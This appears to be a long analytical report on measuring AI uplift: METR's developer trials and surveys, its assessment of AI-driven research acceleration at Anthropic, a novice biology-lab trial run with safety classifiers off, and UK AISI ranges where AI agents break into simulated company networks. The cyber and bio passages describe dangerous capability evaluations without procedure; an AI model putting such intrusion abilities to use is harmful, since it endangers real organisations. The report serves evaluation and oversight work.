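Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, but neither rules out that AI made no difference. METR thought developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

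The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which one compared to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some refused to join a trial that would prohibit AI on half their tasks. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

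For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI would cut three of them to one hour each and make no difference to the other seven, so the total would fall from 40 hours to 31, a saving of about 22 per cent. If the developer submitted only those seven, the trial would show no saving.

METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speed-up. Unfinished tasks may have added to the bias. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. If developers mainly gave up on the harder tasks, the completed no-AI tasks would be easier than the AI ones, making AI look less helpful than it was. Developers who ran agents also had trouble reporting their time, because they often worked on something else while they waited.

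Besides enthusiasm for AI, lower pay probably kept some people away. METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it less attractive to do tasks without AI. METR thought that the missing people and tasks were a minority, which would limit the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger gains within the data. The speed-up for the whole sample was 6 per cent, but the paper estimated 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. These figures are modest even for the most favourable parts of the data, but a reanalysis cannot include the tasks that developers never submitted.

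### A survey of value as well as speed

People who refuse to give up AI for a trial can still answer a survey. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers.

METR was mainly interested in the value of people's work, because measures of speed can mislead when AI changes which tasks they choose to do. METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, on the tasks they do now, and in the value they produce. For example, an academic might spend a tenth of her week using AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI doesn't speed up anything else she does, her uplift on her old tasks is zero. On her present tasks, she works 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast. But she would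 never have made the website without AI, perhaps because it wasn't worth much to her, so the value of her week's work may hardly have changed.

The answers fit this pattern. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. One question asked how many months last month's work would have taken without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, an employer would need to replace them. A third asked what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. The first and third should agree, since someone who would have needed two months should also say they would have produced half the value in one. But the medians differed noticeably, which suggests people found such questions hard.

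The median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 estimate is close to what the developers in the first trial believed at about the same time, although METR measured a slowdown. The two groups were different, so the trial doesn't prove the survey's respondents wrong, but the developers' similar belief does little to support the survey estimate.

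METR had further reasons to doubt the size of the gains. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined. Knowing about the trial may have made their answers more accurate or too cautious, and METR leaned weakly towards more accurate. METR looked closely at the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the published work of two and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others and had too little information about another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value.

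The respondents were also unlikely to be typical. METR found them partly through its staff's contacts, GitHub and X, and only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed took part. People who answer a long survey about AI may have unusually strong views about it.

There is no good reason to expect the survey answers to contain the same error as the 2025 trial, where tasks took about 1.5 times as long as the developers thought. The answers came a year later, from different people with much better tools. Correcting for that error would reduce the median speed-up from three times to about two. METR says it is difficult to determine how much surveys overestimate. The most relevant experiments mostly date from 2024 or earlier and the most relevant surveys from 2025 or later, so better AI may explain part of the difference between their results.

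### What people would give up to keep AI

Another approach is to ask people what they would give up to keep their tools. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29 per cent of salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because it had Claude estimate the salaries, the answers varied widely, and employers receive most of the benefit of faster work.

OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, about how much of their team they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of headcount. If a team's output were proportional to its size, agents would have to make the remaining 60 per cent at least 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive to make up for the loss. Teams that lose 40 per cent of their people usually lose less than 40 per cent of their output, since they can drop the least important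 work, so the implied gain is probably smaller. The result falls within the range of METR's survey, but it is just as hypothetical, because nobody at OpenAI had to make the trade.

Researchers can also estimate the speedup from records of actual use instead of asking people about it, but they still have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) did this with transcripts of seven technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that they did the tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because people choose to use agents for tasks that suit the agents, and those tasks are only part of their work.

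### Two models on the same task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, reports a pilot experiment that tries to keep the advantages of random assignment while letting everyone use AI. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR describes as a 1.8-times speed-up.

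The design addresses several problems with the earlier trials. Participants couldn't hold back the tasks most suited to AI, and people probably had less reason to refuse to take part because they could use a strong model either way. What people do while an agent is running also matters less, because only their active time counts.

But the experiment compares two models, so it can't reveal how much either of them helps. That depends on how long a person without AI would need to reach the same result:

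| Time needed without AI (invented) | Gain from Opus 4.6 | Gain from Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.75 times (a slowdown) | 1.4 times |
| 8 hours | None | 1.8 times |
| 24 hours | 3 times | 5.5 times |

Fable 5 is 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 in every row, so the pilot can't distinguish between the rows. Adding a group without AI would make that possible, but it would again be hard to find people willing to join that group.

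A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes a compromise in which researchers estimate how long a set of tasks takes without AI, then measure how long people take with the latest agents. For example, it estimates that a simple JavaScript interpreter would take 80 hours without AI. Testing each new model on fifty tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost around $10,000. However, any error in the estimates carries over directly into the result. If the interpreter really took 50 hours without AI, a person who finished it in two hours with AI would have worked 25 times faster, not 40.

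The 1.8-fold speedup also applies to only one task, of a kind that suits AI well because the program's running time gives quick feedback, much as in the RE-Bench task of speeding up a training script. Reaching a given result in about half the time doesn't mean achieving twice as much by the end. If the easy improvements run out after five hours, both groups may finish with programs of almost the same speed. Measuring active human time also leaves out the cost of the agents. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, which is twice the cost of an eight-hour day at the $150 an hour METR paid in its first trial.

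There is some evidence that a better model makes less difference in ordinary work. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard on what happened when an American export-control order cut developers off from Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks in June 2026. Most of them went back to Opus 4.8, and their merge rates barely changed. According to the article, starting to use an agent at all made far more difference than using a better one. This doesn't contradict METR's pilot, since Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 and merge rates don't measure hours worked. But it is a reason not to assume that the figure of 1.8 times applies outside the task METR chose.

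### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

All these studies concern individuals and their tasks. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about the pace of AI progress as a whole. Eight of the 18 participants in their pilot were experts in AI forecasting, and at least four of those eight had a research background in AI or a doctorate in computer science. The other ten were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in general forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting platform.

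The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast for at least two years. METR defined progress as growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The speedup would count if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if effective compute had doubled every year from 2018, it would have grown 64-fold in those six years, and it would have to grow eightfold each year to match that in two.

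The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Both groups thought faster growth in physical computing power was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

METR also asked how various test results would change these probabilities. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18 per cent, while the experts' would barely change, to 20.5 per cent. A score above human level on RE-Bench would have changed neither group's forecasts much, because many of them already expected it by 2027. Later models' scores on the benchmark suggest they were largely right. The forecasts support METR's decision to move towards longer and less tidy tasks.

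The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Assuming a threefold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so it did not narrow the gap. Many experts thought such an acceleration would mean that AI had reached general human-level ability. Superforecasters were divided about this, and doubted that even an AI with that ability would quickly overcome physical obstacles and human intervention.

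These medians depend heavily on who took part because there were so few participants. Answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two people could have changed the result considerably.

### How the forecasts look now

By November 2026, a substantial acceleration looked more likely than it had before. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

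This is still some way short of the event in the pilot. A year at twice the old rate would have to be followed by a year at four times the old rate for the two to average three times that rate. METR's estimate also covers only one company and compares recent progress with a later period than 2018 to 2024. As Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, the estimate measures how fast scores rise on an index of tests, which is not the same as effective compute. The last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027, so the outcome is still uncertain. An 8 per cent chance now seems too low, though nobody has repeated the pilot's questions in a way that would confirm this.

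AI also seems to have begun speeding up research before it could do the month-long projects that mattered most to the superforecasters. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports early evidence from a new Epoch AI test that AI can't yet automate AI research. Epoch also tried six models on tasks from its own work, and in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is about right, a forecaster who expected no acceleration until AI matched researchers would have been wrong.

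### Random assignment, self-report and prediction

Only random assignment can separate the effect of AI from the effect of who uses it and on what. People who adopt agents early may be more productive anyway, and comparing users with non-users would count that difference as an effect of AI. But a trial measures the effect only for the people and tasks that enter it, and the second developer trial lost many of the people and tasks that mattered most. METR has considered remedies including shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. The all-or-nothing design would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part.

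Trials that include a group working without AI also get more expensive as AI improves. At $150 an hour, 100 tasks that each take two hours with AI and 20 without would cost $30,000 in the group with AI and $300,000 in the group without it. Comparing new models with older ones avoids most of this cost, so METR will probably rely more on such comparisons. METR could then track how fast the help from AI is growing without knowing how large it was to begin with.

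Surveys are easy enough to repeat every few months, and they can be run inside companies that would never let METR take away their researchers' tools. They also cover work that has no score, such as choosing a research question. But surveys alone can't show whether the answers are accurate. The first developer trial is the only study METR knows of that compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure, and its survey answers were wrong about the direction of the effect. METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, which Anthropic's staff polls have not done, and to ask managers or people who study productivity. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly to compare the gains they predicted with those they later report. That would catch some inconsistencies, though people could be consistent and still wrong.

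Forecasters can consider events that no trial could produce, such as a threefold acceleration of the whole field. But forecasts of how much AI speeds up work have been poor, some too high and others too low. In early 2025, experts expected AI to save developers more than a third of their time, but it slowed them down. In 2026, some well-informed people expected much less acceleration than METR later estimated at Anthropic. Forecasts seem more useful for showing which evidence would change people's minds. The pilot did this for month-long projects, even though its probabilities may be badly off.

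Trials and surveys of individual workers also miss some of the ways AI can speed up progress. Agents increasingly do research without a person working alongside them, and companies reorganise their teams around these agents.

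## What METR found inside Anthropic

Those effects show up mainly in a company's own records. From August to October 2026, METR examined such records at Anthropic, at the company's invitation, to find out whether its models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research. Anthropic had a direct interest in the answer because its safety policy sets a limit on this kind of acceleration.

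### Anthropic's threshold

The policy's name for the limit is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI automating the research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

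For example, if the best sustained pace in the earlier period had been 10 points a year on some index of ability, the threshold would be 20 points a year. Progress would have to double because of AI, but people could still do most of the research.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the current form of the threshold among the changes to the policy since the previous report. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

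### The February risk report

In its previous risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support it.

Much of the argument relied on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. A small sample is a particular problem when the aim is to rule something out. In a hypothetical survey where all 16 respondents said the model could not do their job, up to about one in six of their colleagues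 could still think that it could, at 95 per cent confidence.

The argument also overlooked acceleration short of full automation, as mentioned earlier. The threshold that took effect in July covers that case.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence for a public model that very many people have tried, but it would be much weaker evidence for a model that only the developer's staff can use.

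Anthropic planned to revise its public report in response, so METR wrote a second version of the review but recommended that readers use the first. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR recommended a larger, more detailed survey and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

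### Eleven weeks of access

The assessment that began on 12 August gave METR much more of that evidence. It lasted until 29 October and took the time of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

thezvi quotes METR's list of what it saw. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of the company's gains in algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used for training in many areas, and staff numbers. METR also saw which employees Anthropic credited with which advances, how much code each team produced, and how much the company spent on running AI agents. It conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed beforehand that excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring AI's effect on research met METR frequently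 and did some of the analysis themselves.

Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR was therefore largely interpreting numbers Anthropic had produced, which is a weaker position than in its usual evaluations, where it runs the model itself.

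METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic decided what the public could read. The published version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR explains that some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide.

### A change of slope

The most important evidence left in the public version is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Indices of this kind solve the problem that no single benchmark stays useful for long. Old models score near zero on a hard test, and new models score near 100 per cent on an easy one. The Epoch index gives every model an ability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*, and chooses the values that best predict all the known scores together. In simplified form, the predicted score is

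1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* sets how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link the tests they took. AECI also covers models that Anthropic has not released.

METR then compared how fast the index had risen before and after October 2025. It estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since then, which means that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

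The unreleased models make it hard to explain the trend as a single jump rather than a steeper slope. Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was so much better than its predecessors that it could have raised the whole line once without making it steeper, and thezvi points out that the public models alone fit this account fairly well. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Including the recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model.

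Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave different answers:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

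The 95 per cent interval accounts only for the noise in one method of calculation. METR's own range also allows for the method being wrong, so it is wider and extends below the interval's lower end. Most of the project's staff settled on a figure of about two, although some disagreements remained (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the figure of 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an error. In the invented example above, this would only require the old slope to have been 13.6 points a year instead of 10. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so that adding the competitors' models distorts the result. METR did not decide between the two, so an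 acceleration of about 1.4 times remains a real possibility.

### Training compute and the share due to AI

Anthropic might have progressed faster simply because it trained its models on more chips. An earlier outside analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, suggested this when Mythos Preview came out, partly because leaked information described the model as larger than the Opus models. It said the pace might fall again once computing power returned to its usual trend, but it had no reliable figures for recent models.

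METR had those figures, which aren't public, and was confident in ruling this explanation out. Training compute was already growing in the earlier period, so it can explain a steeper slope only if it began to grow faster. Suppose that compute had been tripling every year and accounted for half of the old slope. For faster compute growth alone to raise the slope to 1.9 times its old value, compute would have had to start growing about 22-fold a year, a change that anyone with access to the company's records would notice.

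This leaves several explanations besides AI. Anthropic may have hired more researchers, found a productive new training method or had more chips for experiments outside the training runs. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this view.

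The guess can be turned into a speed with some arithmetic that is not METR's. If the causes simply add up, the extra pace is 0.9 times the old rate, and AI's part of it is 80 per cent:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

On this reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and the other causes alone about 1.2 times as fast. Multiplying the effects instead of adding them barely changes AI's contribution, which becomes 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67. Changing the inputs matters more. If AI's share of the acceleration is 50 per cent, its contribution falls to 1.45 times. If its share is 80 per cent but the overall acceleration is only 1.3 times, its contribution falls to 1.24 times.

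The figure also leaves out any help AI gave before October 2025. Anthropic's staff were already using Claude then, so the earlier rate was not quite that of a company without AI.

### Twofold progress and twelvefold productivity

Anthropic's staff reported being 12 times as productive with their newest model, double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report, shows how people could work 12 times as fast and yet produce only twice the progress.

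Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress must become three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the old total, it would have to become 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

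Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both researchers and experiments. If both matter equally in the Cobb–Douglas form described earlier, research output grows with the square root of labour when the chips for experiments stay the same. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast then requires speeding up the researchers' work four to nine times.

The last step is to account for how long the faster pace has lasted. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, while its number of human researchers grows no more quickly than before. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new rate. Cotra concludes that keeping that rate might now require about a tenfold boost from AI, close to what the staff reported.

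The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because modest changes in the assumptions change the result a lot. Starting from the 1.7-fold speedup attributed to AI above, instead of a doubling, the first two steps give only about four to six times. The relative importance of labour and experiments makes an even bigger difference. For algorithmic progress to become three times as fast, labour would have to speed up ninefold if the two are equally important, but about fivefold if labour accounts for two-thirds of research output and 27-fold if it accounts for one-third. In Cotra's model, a doubling of progress is therefore compatible with a twelvefold gain for individuals, but also with a fivefold gain.

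There are good reasons to think the staff's figure is too high. It comes from informal polls and interviews, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Taken literally, a twelvefold gain is also an extreme claim. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research about an earlier claim by the company, explains what even a fourfold gain would mean. Anthropic would have to be as happy with its AI as it would be with no AI and technical staff who did all their work four times as fast, including their meetings and their thinking. The post called a gain of that size very unlikely at the time.

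In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

In interviews, staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, and that work it did entirely by itself contributed less. METR saw signs that AI's independent work would soon matter more.

### The August risk report

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had said publicly about the same subject in its August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the company's position as being that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products, and that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

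METR could compare this with a private version of the report, which expressed less certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators that research had become 1.97 times as fast. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

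A difference of 0.03 matters here because the threshold is exactly two. If the best estimate is just below two and the error could go either way, the chance that the company has already crossed it could be close to half. The public wording did not indicate this. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

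METR judged that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe and that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent because the threshold concerns the pace of progress, and a company can improve its models twice as fast as before while they are still unable to cause a catastrophe. The finding of low risk does not cover Models 3 and 4, which Anthropic finished training after that date.

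Cotra goes further than METR and reads the assessment as evidence that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. That seems likely if the estimate of 1.9 is roughly right, since it is close to two and the pace may still be rising. But there are three complications. METR compared progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. METR also measured well-specified tasks, although the policy refers to capabilities overall. And if only the part of the acceleration caused by AI counts, the figure is about 1.7. None of these settles the matter, but a threshold this open to interpretation gives the company a lot of freedom to decide when it has been reached.

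Outsiders have little power over that decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that report. METR did its review because Anthropic had invited it to carry out the wider assessment.

### A late effect of reasoning models

The best public objection to METR's account of the causes comes from nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong. He points to a similar change of slope in the second half of 2024, when the best scores on the public Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast. Nearly all of that speedup came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models, trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to be a plausible cause.

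Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024, but they showed one of about the same size in late 2025, which also appears in the public index. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, about a year later. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, rather than the industry as a whole speeding up twice.

METR accepts part of this, since it thinks causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, also lists unusually slow progress at Anthropic from 2023 to 2025 as a possible reason METR may have overestimated the acceleration. The disagreement is about why progress was still fast a year later. METR attributes this mostly to AI, but OpenAI's pace also stayed high after its change of slope, which suggests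 that a new training method can keep producing gains for a long time.

METR had internal data on reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist has not seen, and may well have used it to test his explanation. Readers can't check whether it did, because Anthropic redacted the reasoning. On the public evidence, attributing 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI looks no better supported than attributing 40 per cent. The acceleration itself is much better supported, because it appears in scores that outsiders can partly reproduce.

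The next year should help show which explanation is right. If the cause was mainly a new training method, progress should continue at about the present rate or slow down as the method matures. If AI is speeding up its own development, progress should speed up further. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line since the change of slope, although the data are sparse. METR, which had more data, mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen again recently.

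Cotra writes that if the gains did compound, a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, and it assumes the kind of self-sustaining loop described earlier. METR concludes more cautiously that there is a significant risk of further acceleration, because it found no clear bottlenecks for the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted this part of the analysis too.

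### Narrow tasks at one company

METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks. Even if AI caused all of it, it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work because, as Lorica notes, much of the evidence involves problems with clear answers. Judgement also lagged behind coding in METR's November tests of public models. A company's models might improve twice as fast at well-specified problems but much more slowly at choosing research directions, which they would need to do well to carry out research without people.

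The 1.9 figure could also be an underestimate. METR warns that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

The results are weak evidence about other companies. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI had its burst of progress earlier and Anthropic has been catching up, so one company's change of slope can't simply be applied to the industry. Anthropic may also use AI for its own research more than other companies do, or more effectively. To find out whether the same thing is happening at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, METR would need similar access there.

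### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied on the day METR published. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He stressed that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial as well as safety grounds.

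Both reasons are plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would interest other developers. They are also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public, which has reasons to keep both trade secrets and embarrassing details private. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The hidden evidence is not necessarily stronger than what METR published. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. thezvi would like Congress to obtain the full report, which would let someone other than METR and Anthropic assess it without making it public.

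McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its threshold. Anthropic had already estimated, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The figure measures who directs the work, not how much the work contributes to progress, so it can't confirm METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration.

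Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such dates depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. An S-shaped curve through only the two published figures, taking the first as 1 per cent, would already have passed 50 per cent in October 2026. At that time, Anthropic's staff were telling METR that AI still mostly worked as their assistant.

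## Biological, cyber and persuasion risks

While METR was studying the pace of research at Anthropic, other organisations were testing whether AI could help novices do laboratory biology, break into company networks or change people's minds. Someone could misuse these abilities in a model that already exists, whereas the main danger of faster AI research comes from the models it leads to. Whether METR chose well depends on how severe each danger could be, how early a test can detect it and how well it can be measured. It also depends on what hazardous information the testing involves and who else is doing the testing.

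### Novices in a biology laboratory

Of the three risks, the biological one could probably do the most direct harm, because a pathogen that spreads between people could kill millions far from where someone released it. A common worry is that AI will give untrained people skills that only specialists have had until now. Leading models already do better than experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But laboratory work also depends on manual skill and habits that are hard to put into words, so a model that can answer an expert's questions may still be unable to help a beginner complete an experiment.

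*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the methods or told them which materials to use.

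The five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent of those with it) and five people without it (6.6 per cent of those without) completed all three.

The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

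The partial results were better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, and it therefore deserves less weight than their planned result.

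The models were least helpful in assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group came to see the models as less useful during the trial. A good score on a written test therefore gives an early warning, but it may be a false one. A laboratory trial is more trustworthy but slow. This one took up to 24,000 hours of participants' time, and its results appeared in February 2026, about six months after it ended. By then the companies had newer models, and nobody knew whether the result still held for them.

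The developers hadn't waited for such evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company claimed to have proof that its model could provide such help. The trial suggests that the companies added safeguards before AI gave novices a large advantage in the laboratory, as they should. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might gain much more from a model because they can already do the manual work and notice when an answer is wrong.

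### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the British science ministry, tests cyber abilities partly by having AI agents attack simulated networks called ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* used a range called "The Last Ones", which requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts and solved AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten.

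These were easy targets, with weak security and nobody defending them. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security. The agent starts with no login details and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that, unlike in the earlier ranges, nobody had planted a way in.

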